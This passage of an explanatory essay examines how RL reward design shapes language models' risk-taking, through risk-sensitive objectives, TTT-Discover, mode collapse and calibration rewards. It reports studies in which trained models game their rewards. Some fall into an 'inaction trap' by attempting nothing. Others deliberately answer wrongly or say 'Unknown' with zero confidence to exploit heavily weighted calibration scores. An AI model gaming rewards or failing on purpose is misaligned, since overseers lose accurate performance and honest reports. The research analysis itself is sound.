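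Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think that this penalty for risk is too large, though some penalty might be sensible because some risky projects are bad. First, on most measures the penalty was steeper for newer topics and less experienced scientists, where reviewers have less information. Second, among the grants that won renewal, the riskier ones generally led to papers that patents cited more often, although for extreme outcomes this reversed once the researchers controlled for earlier productivity.

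The figures are correlations, and they cover only projects that had already won funding once. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, adds that public data don't show whether scientists without a renewal were turned down or never applied, and that nobody has checked the four measures against outside evidence of risk.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which is more tolerant of failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of work. According to MIT News, the study compared 73 Hughes scientists with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a special NIH grant for promising projects. The blogger behind Nintil suspects the effect is too large to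 be true and doubts the approach would work beyond a small elite. Hughes funding is also longer and more open-ended than an NIH grant, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from tolerating failure.

### Where a trained model differs from a scientist

Much of this does not apply to a language model. Gross and Bergstrom's result depends on assuming that scientists dislike effort and fear for their livelihoods, but a model has no career to protect. Their paper also considers a central planner who could raise output to the full 0.25 by paying richly for major discoveries, though this would make scientists' lives more precarious. A developer is in much the same position as that planner, but has no scientists' livelihoods to put at risk. If the developer can recognise a major discovery, nothing in this argument rules out rewarding it with a hundred points.

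A model also does not have to notice an incentive to be shaped by it, because training directly makes high-scoring outputs more common. In this respect, training is closer to natural selection than to an employment contract. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a scientific community in which selection, not deliberate choice, determines how much risk scientists take. Across 1,000 trials for each setting, selection favoured risk-taking more often as the payoff for a risky success grew. A model could therefore become timid without anything like fear or ambition, though the remedy is again a larger reward for risky successes.

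The time horizon in Manso's model carries over better to AI training. When a grader scores a single proposal, the proposal gets no reward for what its failure might teach, much as if only the first period counted for Manso's worker. This disadvantages bold ideas even when λ is 0. Longer tasks can reduce this disadvantage. If a coding agent tries an unusual repair, sees the tests fail and then fixes the program in an ordinary way, a grader that scores only the finished program gives it full marks. Like the third pay scheme in the lemonade game, this lets the agent fail early without losing reward, which a penalty on each failed step would prevent.

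### When doing nothing scores best

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tried a penalty of that kind. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. In one version, the model lost points for each step that Lean rejected and earned nothing for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. Li and Shi call this result the inaction trap, because a model can most reliably avoid rejected steps by not attempting any.

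They also tested three reward schemes without a penalty, and the model kept proving theorems in every run. A fifth scheme combined the penalty with credit for progress. Two of its three runs collapsed, and the third reached perfect success.

The pure penalty is an extreme case of the timidity thesis. It sets V to 0, so no attempt with any chance of failure is worth making, however small λ is. The collapse confirms the arithmetic but reveals little about ordinary training, in which a success earns at least a point. The mixed scheme is closer to that, though three runs are too few to show how much credit a model needs to keep trying. (When a model may abstain, the equivalent collapse is to decline every question.)

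Li and Shi blame the collapse on bad design and argue that penalties work well if the model still earns a reward for the outcome. In their method, a program inspects each action and subtracts points for specific bad ones, such as deleting files in bulk or dropping a database. They tested it with a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, and did five training runs for each method.

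| Per episode | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward plus penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The model became more active while breaking far fewer rules. The small drop in success is within the variation between runs. But both success rates are too low to show whether penalties would hold back a capable model, and Li and Shi acknowledge that this still needs testing. Their simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks give slightly better evidence, because the models could solve them. On those tasks, success stayed high, violations almost disappeared and the number of actions hardly changed.

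To avoid the trap, Li and Shi recommend four things:

- penalise particular actions, never a lack of progress;
- let the reward for the outcome drive the training;
- give credit for the correct alternative to each bad action;
- make sure that the model sometimes tries that alternative, if necessary by showing it examples, and that it cannot game the rule.

Whether rules push a model into inaction depends on which rules are used. On a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as confirming before a call pushed the model back into inaction within a few rounds of training, because it could obey them by never making the risky calls. Rules drawn from the airline's policies avoided this, but on average they did no better than rewarding the outcome alone.

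This method is harder to apply to research ideas. A program can recognise a command that deletes a database as soon as the model issues it, and the command is bad whether or not the task succeeds. A wrong hypothesis usually looks like a right one until somebody tests it. Li and Shi's results therefore support penalising a proposal for an invented citation or a faked result, which a checker could detect directly, but not for turning out to be wrong.

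A developer might instead use a model to judge which ideas are unsound. Li and Shi tested a similar approach on a customer-service task, using a copy of the model to flag rule violations. The copy caught every real violation, and only about 6% of its flags were false alarms. Yet training on its judgements left task success at zero and violations at about 0.94 per episode, while training with an exact rule brought violations down to 0.38. A judge of research ideas would probably raise more false alarms, particularly about unusual ideas.

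## The case that averaging rewards favours safe ideas

A model can learn to avoid long shots without losing points for failure. In the earlier example, a bold idea with a one-in-ten chance of earning 1 point averaged fewer points than a safe idea that always earned 0.3, even with λ at 0. Researchers who hold this view want to change how training uses rewards rather than the penalty for failure.

They argue that discovery depends on the best idea rather than the average, because a researcher who tries many ideas keeps the best one and discards the rest. If a model makes k bold attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 27% for three attempts and 34% for four. The best of any number of safe ideas still earns a reward of 0.3, so the bold strategy does better once k reaches 4, provided that the attempts succeed or fail independently and somebody can recognise the success.

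Mixing safe and bold ideas does better still. If each of the four attempts has a two-thirds chance of being bold, the best one earns an average reward of 0.43, compared with 0.34 when all four are bold, because there is usually a safe idea among the four when the bold ones fail.

### Between the average and the best

One formula covers both goals:

J = (1/β) log E[exp(βr)],

where r is the reward, E is the average over the model's outputs and β is a number that the developer chooses. *CurveRL* (2026) traces this family of objectives to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972.

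The formula comes from the economic theory of choice under risk, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, though with the sign of β reversed. First convert each reward into a utility, (exp(βr) − 1)/β. When β is positive, this curve bends upwards, so each extra point is worth more than the one before. Then average the utilities and find the guaranteed reward J that would be worth the same:

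(exp(βJ) − 1)/β = (E[exp(βr)] − 1)/β.

Solving for J gives the formula. Its behaviour depends on β:

- Near zero, J is roughly the mean reward plus β/2 times the variance, the expansion that *Beyond Expectation* (2026) derives. At zero only the mean is left.
- As β grows, the largest exponential dominates the average, and J approaches the best reward that the model has any chance of getting.
- As β goes to minus infinity, J approaches the worst reward. *TAP* (2026) uses a negative β to make training concentrate on an agent's worst attempts.

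For the bold idea, J is (1/β) log(0.9 + 0.1 exp(β)). For the safe idea, J is 0.3 at every β because the reward never varies.

| β | Value of the bold idea |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.77 |

The bold idea wins once β passes about 2.5. More generally, an idea that pays 1 or nothing beats a sure reward of s when its chance of success is above

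(exp(βs) − 1) / (exp(β) − 1).

When s is 0.3, that threshold is 30% for β close to zero, 13% for β = 2 and 4% for β = 4.

Unlike the best-of-four rule, the exponential formula never favours a mixture of the two ideas. The average of exp(βr) for a mixture lies between the averages for the two ideas, so J is highest when the model always proposes the idea with the higher average. Raising β therefore switches the preferred policy straight from always proposing the safe idea to always proposing the bold one.

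Like removing the penalty, raising β cannot make a model bolder if the grader gives every success the same reward, because for every value of β, J then increases with the chance of passing.

### More weight for hard questions

In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the formula into GRPO and called the result Risk-Sensitive GRPO. For each answer in a group, the algorithm computes exp(βr) from the answer's reward r, divides it by the group's average of those exponentials, subtracts 1 and divides by β. This value replaces the usual advantage, and the rest of the training stays the same.

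Suppose that every answer is right or wrong, with a share m of the group right. The advantage is then (1 − m)c for a right answer and −mc for a wrong one, where

c = (exp(β) − 1) / (β[1 + m(exp(β) − 1)]).

In GRPO that only centres the rewards, c is 1. Risk-Sensitive GRPO multiplies the centred rewards for every answer in a group by the same c, so it changes how much each prompt counts but not the balance between right and wrong answers within the group. At β = 2, c is about 2.3 when one answer in sixteen is right and about 0.46 when fifteen are, so the model learns more from questions it usually fails.

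Raising the wrong-answer penalty λ from 0 to 1 doubles the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which changes the prompts' relative weights just as doubling β would. So if the model cannot abstain and β stays fixed, a heavier penalty makes this kind of training more risk-seeking.

Jiang and colleagues' second argument against averaging concerns how training reaches its goal. A pretrained model already strongly favours certain solutions, and training on average reward may reinforce a decent one at the expense of a better one. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1 point, 1% of the time, a decent answer worth 0.6 points 89% of the time, and a worthless answer otherwise. The average is 0.544, so the best and decent answers both have positive advantages. But the decent answer turns up 89 times as often, and in the simplified setting they analyse, an average-reward update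 raises its probability so much that the best answer becomes rarer. With β at 4, the update instead makes the best answer more common.

Always giving the best answer would also maximise the average here, but training moves away from it at first and may never return. Jiang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever some answer scores between the best and the worst, and that a large enough β prevents it. They also simulated a choice among 100 options, starting the learner near one worth 0.6 when the best was worth 1. The learner stayed at 0.6 when β was below 4 and found the best option when β was 4 or more.

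They then trained five open language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives averages over the six sets for three of the models, with β at 2. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved with one attempt, and pass@32 is the share solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, Risk-Sensitive | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, Risk-Sensitive |
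|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

A competing method that trains directly for pass@k got Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 51.0% with 32 attempts, but only 26.2% with one. Risk-Sensitive GRPO gained less from many attempts but did better on the first.

These results are useful evidence about hard problems with known answers, but weaker evidence about bold ideas, because the grader gives a strange but correct solution the same point as a routine one. Also, the value Jiang and colleagues recommend, β = 2, is too low for the bold idea in the example above to beat the safe one.

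### Training a model on one problem

The argument against averaging is strongest when a developer needs only one result. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as a solution that scores higher than the best one known. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem and returns the best solution found during training. The trained model isn't used afterwards, so its average performance doesn't matter.

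They started with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and repeated four steps 50 times:

1. Choose earlier solutions from an archive as starting points. The rule favours those that scored well or led to a high score, with a bonus for ones that it has rarely used.
2. Have the model write 512 programs, in eight groups of 64.
3. Run and score the programs. A faster program or a tighter mathematical bound earns more, and an invalid one earns nothing.
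4. Compare each program's exp(βr) with the others in its group, and update the model.

The first step also favours the best result, because it ranks each starting point by the highest score it has led to, not the average.

A fixed β worked badly because a large one made learning unstable early in training, while a small one gave improvements little extra weight later. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of cutting a program's running time from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds, which might take a breakthrough but raises a reward proportional to speed by only about 5%. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group of programs, raising it until the weights on those programs are about as concentrated as if training ignored half of them and counted the rest equally. As the scores in a group get closer together, β rises to magnify the differences.

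The next table compares the results with the best human entry or existing method, and with 25,600 attempts by the same model without training. The first task is to improve a bound in a number-theory problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The two speed tests run a calculation from the protein-folding system AlphaFold on different graphics chips. AtCoder runs programming contests. The last task is to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

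| Task | Best human result | Untrained attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| A100 chip, microseconds | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

A run cost about $500. TTT-Discover also set a record on another mathematical inequality, but missed the record on a third and did not clearly beat the best human entry on a second chip-programming task. On the Erdős problem, even attempts made without test-time training improved on the previous AI record of 0.380924, so some of the improvement came from the model itself and the large number of attempts.

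Another test on the H100 chip separates the effect of the objective from the effect of the archive. The figures are the best running times, in microseconds.

| Training | With the archive | Starting from scratch each time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential objective, adaptive β | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

With the archive, average-reward training was only slightly better than no training, while the exponential objective cut the time by another 39%. Fixing β at 2 gave a time between those two, 1,484. Without the archive, the choice of objective made almost no difference. Giving more weight to the best attempts therefore seems to help most when the system can build on them. But this comparison covers only one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

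### Why seeking the maximum can still narrow a search

Rewarding a model for the best of its n attempts does not necessarily reward variety. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that if a grader gives each answer a fixed score, a model can maximise this reward by repeating the top-scoring answer n times. A mixture did best in the example at the start because nobody knew in advance which bold idea would work.

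Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, found such narrowing in TTT-Discover itself. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four of its mathematical tasks and sorted the correct programs by type of method. By the end of training, a single type made up 82% to 93% of the correct programs. Riaz and colleagues attribute this to maximising expected reward, but their baseline already used TTT-Discover's exponential weights, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

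The proposed remedy trains five small add-ons to the same model and keeps them different from one another. A program gets a bonus when the five make different predictions about how it should continue, which suggests that the program is unfamiliar to the model. The search kept at least three types of method in use on every task. The best reward rose by 0.2% to 0.4% on three of the four tasks and fell by 0.03% on the Erdős problem. Each comparison rests on a single run, so gains that small could be luck.

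Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism in *CURIO* that a direction that scores poorly now may score well after some refinement, but training with strong exponential weights drops it early. Their method adds a curiosity bonus. A small network predicts how the model's internal state will change with each fragment of text. When the model departs from its most probable next fragment, it receives a bonus that increases with the network's prediction error. The bonus shrinks as training goes on.

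CURIO beat TTT-Discover on five of six mathematical tasks and tied on the sixth, averaged over three runs, with models of 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters. The largest gain was 18%, on a matrix problem with the largest model. Most other gains were far smaller, and Feng and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. For most tasks, they also chose the bonus size by comparing results on those same tasks, which favours CURIO somewhat. CURIO's programs were more varied, but the measure of variety compared their length, line count and characters, so it could not show whether the underlying ideas differed.

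Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the narrowing to how often each outcome occurs. In their simplified model of average-reward training, two outcomes with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and advantages a₁ and a₂ drift apart at the rate

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

Suppose a model proposes one solution 20% of the time and an equally good one 10% of the time, and everything else it proposes fails. Both solutions have the same advantage, but training reinforces the first twice as much in total because it appears twice as often. The gap between them keeps growing as long as there are failures to replace. A bold idea can therefore lose out to a safe one that earns the same reward, just because the model rarely proposed it at first.

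Inverse probability scaling removes this effect by dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. In the simplified model, training then leads the model to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. If all bold ideas counted as one outcome with an average reward of 0.1, and all safe ideas as another with an average of 0.3, the model would propose bold ideas a quarter of the time. The best of four attempts would then have an average reward of 0.37, which is higher than if all four were safe or all four were bold.

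Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the same evidence. Over five runs, the share of valid hypotheses that the model found rose from 16% to 44% on puzzles about causes, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional shapes and from 10% to 61% on gene interactions. In a drug-design task with 10,000 evaluations, the method found 1,580 different molecules above a demanding quality threshold, compared with 418 for an established method.

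These gains are much larger than those on the mathematical records, but they measure how many good answers a model finds rather than the quality of its best one. The method also needs a reliable count of how often each outcome occurs, and this count is coarse when groups are small. Results on the causal puzzles ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the settings. It would also be harder for a program to check whether two research proposals contain the same idea than whether two molecules are identical.

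### What chasing the best result costs

Large values of β make training noisier because a few attempts can dominate the update. Suppose one attempt in a group of 64 earns 1 point and the rest earn nothing. The successful attempt carries about 10% of the total exponential weight at β = 2 and 99.7% at β = 10. Jiang and colleagues also prove that beyond some point a larger β slows progress towards the best answer, and their models' training rewards did grow more slowly as β rose. They also tried lowering β from a high starting value and using a higher β for harder prompts, but neither gave better single-attempt accuracy than a fixed β of 2.

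No value of β helps if none of the bold ideas in the group succeeds. Eight bold ideas that each have a one-in-ten chance of success will all fail 43% of the time, and any safe idea in the group then scores higher than they do.

Someone who asks only once may also get a worse answer. At β = 4, the objective favours the bold idea in the example, which gives that person 0.1 points on average instead of 0.3. The mathematical tests showed a milder version of this trade-off. Under Risk-Sensitive GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to solve some problems that it had always failed, but also began to sometimes fail problems that it had always solved. Its single-attempt accuracy rose overall, though this isn't guaranteed. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that training for pass@k can lower pass@1 when the changes that help on hard prompts hurt on easy ones. *CurveRL* argues that no objective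 in the family is best in general, so a developer has to choose one based on how people will use the model.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a formula that magnifies rare high scores also magnifies the checker's rare mistakes. Suppose the checker mistakenly gives a worthless proposal the full point one time in twenty, and zero otherwise. The proposal's average reward is 0.05, so ordinary training would favour the safe idea at 0.3. At β = 4, the formula values the proposal at 0.33, so training would favour it instead. Even an accurate score may measure the wrong thing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that their better noise-removal score does not guarantee more valid biology.

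GX-Chen and colleagues tested a possible safeguard on mathematics problems, using eight automated judges, of which six, three or only one had the right answer, depending on the test. Their method takes each judge's highest score among several attempts, then averages these scores across the judges. An answer that one judge wrongly accepts can therefore raise the average by at most an eighth of a point. As the judges became less reliable, the method held up better than ordinary training and two approaches that marked answers down when the judges disagreed.

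## The case for bold answers with honest confidence

When a grader penalizes wrong answers, an unsure model can either answer or decline. If the grader scored the model's stated confidence as well as its answer, the model could instead give its best answer every time and say how likely that answer is to be right. Weather forecasters do this every day when they attach a probability to their forecasts, and nobody accuses them of bluffing when they give a 30% chance of rain and it stays dry.

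### Why truthful confidence pays best

This only works if honesty earns the most points. A scoring rule for confidence takes the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and returns a loss. The rule is proper if the expected loss is lowest when q equals p, the true chance of being right. Two proper scoring rules are in common use:

- The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is (outcome − q)².
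- The log score is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

Suppose a model's answer has a 40% chance of being right. The table shows the average loss for different stated confidences.

| Stated confidence | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 1.42 |
| 99% | 0.59 | 2.77 |
| 100% | 0.60 | infinite |

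The Brier loss and the log loss are both lowest, on average, when the model states its true 40% chance of being right. The average Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence. The model can't avoid the first term without finding a better answer, and the second term is the added loss from misstating its confidence. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, but the log loss for a confident error has no limit.

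Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the distance between q and the outcome, a model that is 40% confident would lose 0.48 on average by saying 40% and only 0.40 by saying 0%. It would do best to report 0% whenever its confidence is below one half and 100% whenever it is above.

### Training for correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the ordinary reward for a right answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it, usually writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is

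outcome − (q − outcome)².

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses only 0.01.

A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, but this doesn't maximize its reward. The proof has two steps. First, the point for a right answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, so whatever answer the model has chosen, it does best to state its true chance of being right, p. Second, an honest model's average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

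A long shot therefore loses no points on average if the model states its confidence honestly. An answer with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns an average of 0.01 points, compared with −0.8 under a wrong-answer penalty λ of 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs so that the model had good reason to be unsure. A second set had 15,000 math problems. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

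| Training | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

A model could get a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy every time, even though this wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The RLCR model did somewhat better: on HotpotQA, it gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. The model trained on correctness alone did so 50% of the time, the same as chance, because it stated at least 90% confidence on almost every answer.

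Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to do this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

They also trained a model that earned half a point for abstaining, equivalent to a λ of 1. When they made this model answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. They say this is because a reward for abstaining teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold. But RLCR had an advantage in this comparison, because the other reward never scored the model's stated confidence.

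The gains varied between models. On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the calibration error of OLMo-2-7B from 0.38 to 0.09, but that of Qwen3-8B only from 0.36 to 0.23. An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), RLCR provides the right incentive for calibration but does not guarantee it, so developers still have to test the trained model on new questions.

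Other methods apply the same score differently. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model without reinforcement learning, applying a version of the Brier score to the probabilities the model gives each possible confidence statement. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses partway through its reasoning.

### One answer for users with different thresholds

Kalai and colleagues want each question to include a minimum confidence for answering. This could be unnecessary if the model gives its confidence with its answer. A user who needs 95% certainty could then treat anything below that as "I don't know", while a user who can easily check the answer might accept 20%.

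*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the two approaches are closely related. In Terven and colleagues' scoring with an answer threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and a blank earns 0. If the model states a confidence q, and the grader counts its answer only when q is at least t, then a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. Doubling these scores gives the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

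RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, with equal weight on each. A developer who expects demanding users could put more weight on high thresholds, and the result would still be a proper scoring rule.

### When it pays to be wrong on purpose

The proof for RLCR depends on the balance between its two terms. If calibration counts for too much, a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose and stating low confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They consider any scheme in which a right answer earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q), and they call it non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

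1. Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers the reward for a wrong one.
2. Stating the true chance of being right earns the most on average.
3. An honest model earns more on average when its answer is more likely to be right.

The second condition implies the first, which leaves the third to check. As an honest model's chance of being right rises, its average reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at confidence p. This difference is smallest at zero confidence, because f rises with confidence and g falls. A proper scheme is therefore safe if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero.

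Brier-k is the RLCR reward with the Brier term multiplied by k. With stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −kq². At zero confidence these are 1 − k and 0, so a wrong answer earns more than a right one if k is above 1. The scheme is therefore safe only for k up to 1, which is the value RLCR uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* writes the reward as a weighted average of correctness and calibration, which is safe only if correctness gets at least half the weight.

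The next table shows the average reward for an honest best effort under three schemes. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0 under all three.

| Chance of being right | Brier-1 | Brier-2 | 1 point for a right answer, minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

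A model does better by failing on purpose when its chance of being right is below 50% under Brier-2, or below about 65% under the log scheme. Reducing the weight on the log score helps, but no fixed weight removes this incentive at every confidence level, because the log loss has no upper limit.

The model can make this deliberate mistake without lying, by replying "Unknown" with zero confidence, which the grader marks as wrong. Too much weight on calibration therefore has much the same effect as a wrong-answer penalty. Under Brier-k with k above 1, the model scores better on average by giving up when its chance of being right is below (k − 1)/k. A wrong-answer penalty of λ = k − 1 sets the same threshold. For example, Brier-2 and a 1-point penalty both favor giving up when that chance is below 50%.

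### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues took a Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained for correctness and trained it further using the Brier score, with no reward for correctness. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero. They avoided this by applying the Brier score training only to the analysis and the stated confidence, not to the answer. Accuracy was then 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

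Another experiment combined the log score with a reward for correctness. In a toy game, the model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next draw. The model trained with the log score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence and got nothing right, while the one trained with RLCR got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, however, the log version got 59.5% right.

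Tan and colleagues found that models deliberately failed on ordinary datasets even when the reward included a point for correctness. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain math problems, and HotpotQA-Modified omits some of the paragraphs needed to answer its questions. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Model and dataset | Correctness only | Brier-1 | Brier-2 | Correctness plus log | Brier alone | Log alone |
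|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 63.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DeepMath-103K | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA-Modified | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA-Modified | 43.7% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 33.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

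Qwen3-4B also collapsed on DeepMath-103K, to 0.6% under the Brier score alone and 0.06% under the log score alone. The other results for that pairing are hard to interpret because many of the model's outputs were in the wrong format. The hackable log scheme reached 79% there, while correctness alone reached only 45%.

The collapsed models had almost perfect calibration. Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on BigMath was 0.005 under either score alone, lower than under any scheme that kept the model useful. Choosing models by calibration alone would therefore favor the collapsed ones.

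Partial failures may be harder to notice. With Brier-2 on HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 63% to 53% when both necessary paragraphs were present, from 43% to 23% when one was missing, and from 21% to 10% when both were missing. This pattern matches the theory, because the incentive to fail applies to questions the model would probably get wrong anyway. But the same scheme did almost no damage on BigMath, even on the hard problems, which the model got right only about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open why hacking appears in some runs but not others.

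They also found that a log score can work if its weight is small and the model cannot state a confidence too close to zero. With a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of 1 in 202, Qwen2.5-3B was about as accurate as with correctness-only training on all four datasets.

Rewarding honest confidence may still reduce accuracy slightly. In the five rows above and four similar comparisons by Damani and colleagues, accuracy on familiar tasks was 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points lower with the Brier term than with correctness alone. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all nine are in the same direction. The proofs show which behaviour earns the most reward, but they don't establish that training will produce it.

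### Choosing which way to err

A trained model will never be perfectly calibrated, so a developer may care whether it errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues order non-hackable reward schemes by how strongly they discourage overconfidence. Rewarding correctness alone does not discourage it at all. Brier-1, in the middle, penalizes overstating and understating confidence equally. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores penalizes overstating more. It gives a right answer a reward of q, the model's stated confidence, and a wrong answer q + ln(1 − q).

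The next table shows the penalty each scheme gives a model whose true chance of being correct is 50%, and how far Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy after training. Overconfidence-4 is one of the schemes that lean towards overconfidence.

| Scheme | Cost of saying 70% | Cost of saying 30% | Excess confidence, BigMath | Excess confidence, HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
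| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 31.7 points | 54.7 points |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 3.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.5 points | 4.6 points |

The BigMath results follow the expected order, but on HotpotQA-Modified the scheme that should encourage overconfidence produced the least overconfidence. Scoring confidence at all produces the large improvement, and the choice among proper schemes matters less.

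A non-hackable scheme can still train a model badly. The hybrid meets all three conditions, but on DeepMath-103K it brought Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy down to 26.4%, compared with 42.4% when the reward was for correctness alone.

### From answers to research ideas

A model that reports its confidence honestly has no reason to stay silent, but it still has a reason to propose safe ideas. If the grader gives one point to every idea that works, an honest model earns an average of p² under RLCR, where p is the idea's chance of success. An idea with a 90% chance earns 0.81 points on average, and one with a 10% chance earns 0.01. The third condition for a non-hackable scheme, that a likelier success must earn more, requires this preference for safe ideas.

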